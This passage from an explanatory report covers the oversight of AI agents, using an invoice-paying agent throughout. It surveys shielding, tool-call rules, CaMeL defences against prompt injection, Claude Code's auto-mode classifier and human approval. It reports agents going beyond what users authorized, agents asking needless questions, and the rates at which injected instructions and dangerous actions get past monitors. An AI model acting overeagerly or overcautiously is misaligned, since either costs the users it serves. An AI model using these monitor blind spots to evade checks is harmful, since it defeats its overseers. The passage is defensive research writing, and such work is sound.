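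A process reward model would not help here, because it scores each step on whether it is correct and useful for the task as given. An invoice agent that had learned to avoid supplier complaints could pay a forged invoice without making a mistake in its reasoning.

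## Automated rules that block or replace an agent's actions

A payment rule can block payment of a forged invoice even when the agent's intent is unknown, because it only checks whether the company allows the transfer. For example, it can block any transfer to an account missing from the supplier register.

Actions are easier to control than reasoning, partly because a tool call has named fields. A program can check an account number exactly against a register of accounts, whereas reasoning can express the same plan in many ways. More importantly, the software that carries out tool calls can block one even if the written reasoning didn't reflect how the model chose the action, or if correcting that reasoning would not have changed the action.

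The drawback of checking tool calls is that they contain little information about why the agent made them. A $4,800 transfer to a print shop looks the same whether or not the shop printed anything.

### What a checkpoint needs

The idea of such a checkpoint goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the United States Air Force. It introduced the "reference monitor," which enforces the rules about who may access what on a computer, according to *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, part of a later American standard for secure computers. myctrl.tools' *AC-25 Reference Monitor* reproduces the three requirements from a current standard: every access passes through the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

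These requirements affect the design of the whole invoice system. If every payment has to pass through the checkpoint, the agent can't also have a browser with access to the company's bank account. The agent must not have permission to edit the supplier register either, because it could then get around a rule that relies on the register. People can more or less completely test twenty lines of code that look up an account number, but not a language model that judges whether a payment seems reasonable.

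### Computing which actions are safe

A rule that blocks only the forbidden event may act too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for intervening early enough. A separate component, called a shield, restricts what the agent can do during and after training. The method computes the shield in advance from a rule that must always hold and a simplified model of how the environment can respond.

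The computation looks for states from which the agent can always avoid a violation. As *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines it, a state is safe if the agent has some strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. To find these states, start with the set F of all states that do not themselves break the rule, and repeatedly remove any state in which no action is certain to stay inside the set:

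W₀ = F

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every possible next state is in Wₖ }

When a round removes no states, the remaining set W is the safe region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are in W.

Suppose the invoice company's rule is that no money may go to a new account until the supplier has confirmed it. The bank puts payments in a queue and locks the queue at some point in the afternoon. A payment to a new account can then be in one of five states:

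| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Hold the payment | Draft |
| Draft | Have a clerk telephone the supplier | Draft, Confirmed |
| Draft | Submit to the bank | Queued |
| Confirmed | Hold or submit | Confirmed |
| Queued | Wait | Locked |
| Queued | Cancel | Draft, Locked |
| Locked | Wait | Sent |
| Sent | None | The payment has broken the rule |

Only Sent breaks the rule, so W₀ contains the other four states. The only action in Locked leads to Sent, so the first round removes Locked. In Queued, waiting leads to Locked, and so does canceling if the bank locks the queue first, so the next round removes Queued. Draft and Confirmed stay because the agent can hold the payment in either state. The shield therefore blocks the agent from submitting a draft to the bank, two steps before the money would leave.

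The result depends on the word "certain." If the bank guaranteed that every cancellation would succeed, Queued would stay in the safe region. The shield would then let the agent submit the draft, but after that it would allow only the cancellation.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a water tank that must neither overflow at 100 liters nor run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 liters to 100. Even this simple tank produces 602 combined states.

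Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if the model allows some environment in which that action could lead to a violation. The proof assumes that the model covers everything the environment can do, so the guarantee no longer applies if the tank springs a leak or the bank starts sending urgent payments without a queue.

Newer tools make shields easier to build for small, well-defined worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the model of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. The user can set a threshold for the probability of an accident, which is useful when perfect safety may be impossible, as on a slippery floor. A payment also has few enough states for this approach, but an inbox has too many to list.

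### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A "post-posed" shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unsafe. For the invoice agent, a preemptive shield could withhold the tool for submitting payments until the supplier has confirmed the account. A post-posed shield could replace an attempt to submit the payment with a request for a telephone call.

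Replacement works with an agent that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But the shield has to choose the replacement, and any safe action satisfies the rule, including one that achieves nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. During training, the agent can receive either a penalty for its unsafe choice or the reward for the replacement action. In both cases it may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

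When a rule replaces a language model's action, the result returned to the model has to report what happened instead. Otherwise the agent might record a cleaning firm's invoice as paid when the payment is still waiting for a telephone call.

Control engineers use a similar device, the safety filter, for actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle or a rate of flow. The filter changes the proposed action u₀ as little as possible:

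u* = the value of u that minimizes (u − u₀)² while satisfying the safety constraint

Suppose the water tank has an adjustable valve and contains 96 liters, and the level must not exceed 99. The controller proposes an inflow of 2 liters per second for the next three seconds. In the worst case nothing flows out, so an inflow of u liters per second must satisfy 96 + 3u ≤ 99, or u ≤ 1. The filter therefore reduces the inflow to 1 liter per second. It would not have changed a proposal of 0.5 liters per second.

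Replacing a blocked action with the closest permitted one makes sense for a valve, because slightly less water has nearly the same effect, but it makes much less sense for a payment. If a rule limits payments to the print shop to $10,000, a $48,000 payment would become a $10,000 payment, which is still wrong. The registered account number closest to the fraudster's presumably belongs to an unrelated supplier. An invoice agent therefore needs a replacement that does nothing irreversible, such as holding the payment and asking a clerk.

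### Rules for tool calls

Most rules for language-model agents apply to particular tool calls because nobody can model an agent's whole environment. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, when an agent attempts a financial transaction, a rule might check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, require the user's confirmation. People can write the rules or approve ones that software proposes.

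A rule of this form for the invoice agent could be:

```
when:    the agent calls send_payment(supplier, account, amount)
check:   account matches the supplier register, and
         amount <= 3 x the largest payment to this supplier last year
if not:  hold the payment and ask a clerk
```

The rule holds the payment to the cleaning firm's supposed new account. If the company's largest payment to the print shop last year was $5,000, the limit is $15,000. The rule then also holds the $48,000 payment but would let the correct payment of $4,800 through.

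The rule would miss a smaller misreading, such as reading $4,800 as $8,400, and a duplicate of an invoice the company has already paid. Because it runs only when the agent tries to pay, it would also never detect an agent that holds back payments to small suppliers to improve the cash balance.

Rules also block legitimate work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tests Progent, another rule language, with one set of permitted actions for each agent. The rules blocked 97.7% of attacks, but the agents completed only 69.2% of their legitimate tasks. The paper's own system, also called Agent-Sentry, uses a trained classifier and asks a language model to judge about 3% of tool calls. In its fullest configuration, it preserved 99.8% of legitimate tasks and blocked 94.4% of attacks, letting through more than twice as many attacks as the fixed rules (5.6% compared with 2.3%). The comparison used the paper's own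 benchmark, which may favor its system.

### Tracking where each value came from

A rule for payments does not restrict the agent's other tools. The fraudulent email might also contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This kind of attack, in which a model obeys text it was only supposed to read, is called prompt injection. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is meant to limit what such text can do, whatever it contains.

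CaMeL divides the work between two models. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails. A "quarantined" model reads them and returns values such as amounts and dates, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the invoices, the program might be:

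```
for mail in read_inbox():
    inv = quarantined_model("Extract the invoice details", mail)
    if inv.due_date <= today:
        send_payment(inv.supplier, inv.account, inv.amount)
```

This program has no step that forwards email, and no email can add one. Untrusted text can affect which branch runs, for example through the due date, but the privileged model has already written all the branches.

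The fraudulent email can still supply a false account number. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on its inputs and their labels.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a rule for payments. In their notation, AG means that something holds at every point on every possible path:

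AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )

Under this rule, neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source. The rule would stop the payment to the fraudster, but it would also stop every other invoice payment, because all the amounts arrive by email. The company would have to accept an amount from an email when the account matches the register and the amount is under the limit, as in the earlier rule. CaMeL's labels would still help a clerk reviewing a held payment, because they would show that the new account number came from an email.

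CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time while the program runs, so if a program breaks a rule at its last step, the earlier steps have already happened. CaMeLoT adds a check before the first tool call. It turns the program into a finite set of states and transitions, like the payment example above, and a model checker searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program.

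A check done before the agent's program runs can cover rules about the whole run, for instance that every invoice the agent opens must end up either paid or with a clerk. The check treats each loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual amounts can only be checked once the program is running.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

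Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, chat and travel, and 35 goals for attackers who plant instructions in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of tasks completed with policies on. Using AgentDojo and another benchmark, Agent-Sentry's developers found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks, and took 26.6 seconds per run. Their own system blocked 94.3% of attacks, completed 95.1% of tasks and took 4.3 seconds per run.

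Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of the policies from that of the two-model design. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies on and off. They also tested Randori, an agent of their own with similar controls. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, counting only attacks on runs that finished:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks (GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5) | Successful attacks (GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5) |
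|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% / 71% | 1 of 240 / 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% / 37.5% | 0 of 231 / 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75% / 65% | 2 of 432 / 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more. The policies still seem to have roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL could complete, but they stopped the few attacks that the design alone had not. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call that the program for that task would never contain, so keeping the privileged model away from the data was usually enough to stop it.

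Randori did better by allowing exceptions. Its model writes the program before reading any outside data, and while writing it can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a particular use. Both of Randori's failures came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a text file that an attacker has replaced. Labels show that the instructions came from the file, but they can't settle this case because the user asked the agent to follow that file. Without the exception, Randori blocks both the attack and the legitimate task.

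An invoice agent is constantly in this position because its job is to follow payment instructions from outsiders. To tell the cleaning firm's real account from a false one, the company needs another source of information, such as the supplier register or a phone call.

Even without policies, the two-model design makes some tasks harder. The privileged model has to write a program for data it can't see, so it must know the data's form in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with five models on 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may therefore shrink further as models get better at writing such programs.

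Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL in groups of agents, in which a coordinator gives tasks to specialists. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36% and 25% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that more adaptive attacks might succeed.

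The remaining attacks show that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a group. Text that one agent correctly treats as data can reach another agent as part of its instructions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and data separately, and had the interpreter enforce the separation, no attack succeeded. The separation lowered the completion rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

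### What CaMeL assumes

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy and only outside data may be hostile. Tallam and Miller object that a user can be deceived too, for example into pasting an attacker's text into a request. They also point out that a company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policies, which could become inconsistent. They propose strict checks and multi-factor approval for irreversible actions such as bank transfers, with lighter checks for harmless ones. The proposal seems sensible, but they did not test all of it.

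The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that let a program reveal secret information despite the policies. They wrote an interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it tracks information correctly. The proof excludes data that the program has deliberately marked as acceptable, and it assumes that developers have labeled the sources correctly. CaMeL's interpreter checks every tool call, as a reference monitor must, but it is so complicated that it is hard to verify without such a proof.

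The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes by the models. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that tracking where information comes from can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but not against a model that misunderstands its task. If the quarantined model misreads the print shop's scan as $48,000, the label will still correctly show that the amount came from the print shop's email.

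Kolluri and colleagues argue that low completion rates make these systems look worse than they are. An ordinary agent in a sensitive job has to ask a person to approve every consequential action, but an agent with labels and policies has to ask only when a policy does not permit the action. The researchers compared agents using the model o3-mini on AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The agent that asked about every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing approval. Adding labels and policies raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model, reached 50.1%.

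The fourth agent, Prudentia, uses the same controls as FIDES but also gives the planning model the policies. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without approval. Without the policies, a planning model may choose a blocked route when a permitted one is available. Giving the invoice agent the rule that payments must use registered accounts could prevent some needless refusals, and the interpreter would still enforce the rule if the agent didn't follow it.

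### Automatic review in a coding agent

Programming agents do such varied work that precise rules cover only part of it. For example, whether deleting a folder is acceptable may depend on what the user asked for an hour earlier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a language model makes such decisions in place of the user.

Auto mode allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. A classifier checks the rest before they run. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and if the decision is to block, it reasons at greater length before making a final decision. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletions, sending internal data elsewhere and switching off logs. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer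 way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the reasoning so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that a bad action was harmless, and removed the results because they might contain planted instructions. Auto mode therefore complements the monitors that read reasoning. It can catch a harmful action with innocent-looking reasoning, and they can catch a bad plan whose individual actions look harmless.

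Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
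|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only what the quick check flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the quick check missed. It also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rates. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 tool calls, if false alarms are independent across calls. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm.

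The 17% miss rate is less certain than the other figures because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It is similarly hard to judge what a user has agreed to when an agent pays invoices. An instruction to pay all due invoices covers paying the cleaning firm, but it doesn't clearly cover sending the money to a new account.

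In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in an experiment, while paid human testers blocked 13.6% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, searched for attacks that auto mode's classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks, including ones Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

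In a separate test of planted instructions, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with less favorable results. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 scenarios involving tasks such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files. They varied how specific the request was, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the situation was. Of the 142 actions they judged dangerous, auto mode let 115 through, or 81%. It also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions.

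These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorized, so the miss rate does not describe ordinary use. Another language model made the initial judgments, and people then checked them. The checkpoint missed some dangerous actions because 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

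Anthropic does not present auto mode as a guarantee, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The invoice company could use a similar classifier to judge unusual requests. For bank accounts, it can more simply use code to compare the account number with the register, without having to infer whether anyone agreed to the change.

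## People as approvers, editors and interrupters

Automated rules can hold the payment to the cleaning firm's supposed new account, but a person still has to phone the firm to check the account. People can approve an agent's step before it happens, edit the plan or reasoning that later steps depend on, or interrupt the agent while it works.

| Role | What the person sees | Time to decide | What the person can still prevent |
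|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | One proposed action, such as a payment with its supplier, account and amount | As long as the agent can wait, though many people take only seconds | The proposed action, but not the effects of earlier ones |
| Editor | A plan, a record or a stretch of reasoning | Often minutes, before the agent acts on the text | Everything that depends on the text, if the system uses the edited version |
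| Interrupter | A running account of what the agent is doing | Until the next irreversible action | Only actions that have not yet taken effect |

The software pauses the agent automatically for an approver, but an interrupter has to notice a problem before stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. If the invoice agent starts sending payments one minute into such a long run, a clerk who checks after ten minutes can stop only the payments that haven't gone out yet.

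### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They name four conditions that a person must meet to do this, and that together are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper leaves open how much is enough for a given job.

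Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what its actions lead to. The invoice clerk has it if no money moves without the clerk's approval. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options," such as a stop button that doesn't work. A busy clerk's approval button comes close to being a pseudo-option if the company's software releases every unanswered payment at the end of the day. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

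Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that reduces it. For the print shop's invoice, showing the scan next to the $48,000 figure could be enough. For the cleaning firm, the clerk needs a phone number from the supplier register, since the one in the email may belong to the fraudster.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes continuing to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Even a conscientious clerk has the same problem when approving hundreds of correct invoices for every wrong one.

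The last condition is that the person wants to reduce the risk while weighing other interests fairly. A clerk whose manager also judges them on how quickly suppliers get paid has a reason to approve doubtful invoices. Making people explain their decisions can help, but if the clerk has to write a report only after holding a payment, approving becomes the easier choice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, adds that designers can't prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

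Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So a company that hides the scan from the clerk can't fairly blame the clerk for approving $48,000.

### What people catch when they approve single actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It is most likely with systems that usually work well, because people can reasonably turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may stop checking even when they should.

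Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions are probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people review, and there they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Each of the 1,053 testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what the evaluation measured.

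The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands, did equally well throughout. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the testers had little to lose at the beginning too.

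The testers would also have added little as a second check on auto mode. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked six of those. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant asking a person about every action.

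Many users give up the role of approver. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approves certain commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An approval requirement that annoys people can therefore give them less control than a less demanding one.

### Where people do push back

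The same users who reject only 3% of individual actions reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these plans are surely rejected over taste or changed requirements, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans. It does show that people read plans and are willing to reject them, even though the findings above support the charge that human approval is a formality.

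A plan gives the reader more to judge because it connects the actions to the goal, and it comes before the agent has done much work. Plans can also be short. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft system in which a person and a web-browsing agent first agree on a plan, the median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. A clerk could read "pay the 14 invoices due today, including one to a new account" in a few seconds and object to the payment to the new account. That payment would be much easier to miss as the ninth of 14 approval requests.

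Magentic-UI's developers also tested how much occasional help from a user improves the agent's performance. They used a language model to simulate the user, gave it a human-written plan for each task, and told it to guide the agent without revealing the answer. On 162 tasks that required web searches, documents or code, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Oversight doesn't account for all of the improvement, because in 18% of tasks the agent produced no answer and the simulated user answered instead. In a second test, the simulated user had no plan but was a stronger model than the agent, and the success rate was 42.6%.

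Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators identified errors by automated systems. They also describe a better way to ask people questions, in which a classifier returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. For the print shop's scan, the reading step could return both $4,800 and $48,000. The clerk would then have to look at the scan to answer, whereas a button marked "approve" makes it easy to accept whatever figure is next to it.

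Asking the clerk to type the amount before seeing the agent's figure would go further. People who have seen a machine's answer tend to notice evidence that agrees with it, and a smudge after "4,800" looks more like a zero to someone who has just read "48,000." Sterz and colleagues report that having people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, although people like such systems less. Showing people a system's errors during training can also help them recognize errors later.

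### Editing plans and reasoning

Researchers began looking for ways to let people edit intermediate text before reasoning models existed. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) proposed chaining separate model calls to make language models more transparent and controllable. Later systems applied the idea to a model's reasoning. *Vis-CoT* (2025) turns a chain of thought into a graph in which users can remove wrong branches and add their own premises. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 24 percentage points over non-interactive methods.

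People may not use such tools unless something prompts them to. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested a system called Hippo, which shows a model's reasoning as a tree and stops at certain points to ask for the user's view. Sixteen regular chatbot users tried both Hippo and an ordinary block of editable reasoning text. They worked on personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose minds were failing.

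On a seven-point scale, the participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain text. They could edit the reasoning in both, but one participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four of the 16 added their own experiences or opinions to the plain text. Even with Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless the system asked them to. Before the study, 11 of the 16 had rarely or never read a model's reasoning.

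Participants felt more in control with Hippo, but the study can't show whether they made better decisions, because its dilemmas had no right answer. After using Hippo, seven participants were more cautious about the final answer and seven were less cautious. One of the less cautious participants explained that they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback because they had worked on the reasoning. This trust could be misplaced, since models often ignore edits.

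*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with that problem by having the model start again. The user edits the model's written solution like a document. Software then compares the two versions, highlights the user's changes, removes filler and most of what followed the edit, and hides numbers in the unedited text so that the model can't copy them. A second model turns the result into a compact prompt. The first model receives this prompt with the original question and writes a new solution. Because the edits reach the model through a new prompt, the method doesn't require access to its hidden reasoning.

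The researchers compared this method with the usual practice of telling the model in a follow-up message what it got wrong. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the model was right 54% of the time without any correction. Corrections raised its success rate as follows:

| Method of correction | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error in a message | 65% | 80% |
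| Editing the solution | 75% | 87% |
| Editing, with the user doing some of the calculations | 82% | 92% |

Edits fixed the step they were aimed at more often than messages did. With Claude 3.7, the rate rose from 71% for messages to 83% for edits, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were similar. Edits still failed between about 10% and 21% of the time, even when the correction was good.

In the large tests, a program with access to the reference solutions played the user, so the results show how well the model responds to someone who knows what is wrong. They don't show how often people would find the error. On 200 hard problems that the model had failed at first, university students got it to the right answer 172 times within four rounds, compared with 150 for the program. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits people who understand the task, and that a model may follow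 a wrong edit and then make up reasons for it. For example, if the clerk types $480 by mistake, the agent may well explain why $480 is correct.

### Interrupting agents, and agents that interrupt people

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

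Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. The study also doesn't show how many serious mistakes they failed to interrupt.

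Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Programming suits this kind of supervision because people can test code and usually restore an earlier version, which they can't do with payments.

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These stops let a person deal with a problem without having to watch for it. But they depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and the invoice agent that confidently misread $4,800 would have had no reason to ask.

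The opposite failure is an agent that asks when the answer is already clear. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a small test in which an agent is given requests such as "send the draft addressed to Sam." If there is only one such draft, the agent should send it. Four of the five models asked a needless question on more than 80% of such requests, and the fifth on about 36%. These rates are not typical of language models in general, because the researchers selected models that made this mistake. The models were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

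To measure the cost to a supervisor, Zavattari and colleagues define a burden

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of tasks, W the number that the supervisor watches, and I the number of those in which the supervisor has to step in. Suppose a clerk watches 100 of 200 tasks and has to step in on 60 of them (these numbers are invented). The burden is (100 + 120) / 200 = 1.1. If the clerk has to step in on only five, it falls to 0.55. Most of what remains is the cost of watching, which falls only if the clerk comes to trust the agent enough to watch less.

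Telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions didn't help. In three runs of 200 tasks with one model, a simulated supervisor had to step in 67, 65 and 72 times without the instruction, and 80, 66 and 82 times with it. The researchers then steered the model's internal values, but only when those values indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question. This reduced the interventions to 9, 0 and 2, and the model still asked nearly all of its necessary questions.

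In four of the five models, the internal values correctly indicated that the request was clear even when the model then asked about it. Making these models better at recognizing unclear requests would therefore probably not stop the needless questions. A company that only uses a model through a provider's interface can't steer it this way, but it can count needless questions before choosing a model.

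### An attention budget

How much people can check depends on simple arithmetic. If a clerk has T seconds per hour for oversight, the agent takes n steps per hour, and a careful review takes t seconds, the share of steps the clerk can read is

T / (n · t)

Suppose the invoice agent handles 60 invoices an hour in ten steps each, so n is 600. The clerk has other duties and can spend 15 minutes of each hour on oversight, so T is 900 seconds. If a careful review takes 20 seconds, reviewing every step would take 12,000 seconds, which is more than three full-time clerks could do in an hour. The clerk can review 7.5% of the steps. If the agent asked a needless question about 80% of its invoices, answering those 48 questions at 20 seconds each would take 960 seconds, more than the whole budget.

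Suppose that one payment in a given hour is fraudulent, that one step in the run would reveal the fraud, and that a careful review of that step has a 90% chance of catching it. The company also has a rule that flags 12 payments an hour, for reasons such as a new account or an unusual amount, and catches 80% of fraudulent payments this way. The catch rate in the first row is based on the assumption that the clerk does as well as Anthropic's testers did late in a session. All the other numbers are invented.

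| Policy | Reviews per hour | Time for each | Chance of catching the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 600 | 1.5 seconds | About 5% |
| Read a random sample of steps | 45 | 20 seconds | 0.075 × 0.9, or about 7% |
| Review only flagged payments | 12 | 60 seconds | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |

Escalating only the risky payments works much better here, and it uses only 720 of the 900 seconds. But the result depends almost entirely on how well the rule flags fraud. If it flagged only 20% of fraudulent payments, the chance of catching one would fall to 18%, and even a perfect clerk could raise that only to 20%.

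The remaining 180 seconds would be enough to check nine randomly chosen steps per hour, or 360 in a 40-hour week. This has little chance of catching a single fraud, but it is a good way to discover a recurring fault that the rule misses. If 1% of steps have the fault, the chance that the week's sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%, though the clerk would still have to recognize the fault.

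Another policy is to ask about every irreversible step. Most agents would rarely have to ask. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for customers appear irreversible, which would be about five of the 600 steps. Magentic-UI works roughly this way. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about the "always" actions, runs the "never" actions without asking, and has a language model decide whether to ask about the "possibly" actions. But an invoice agent's main job, making payments, is irreversible. It makes 60 an hour, which would leave the clerk 15 seconds for each.

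Even with good escalation, nearly all the flagged payments will be legitimate, and the clerk may get into the habit of approving them. The company could test for this, much as Anthropic did, by occasionally including a test invoice that looks fraudulent and recording whether the clerk stops it. Software would block the payment either way. The results would replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure.

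### What European law requires

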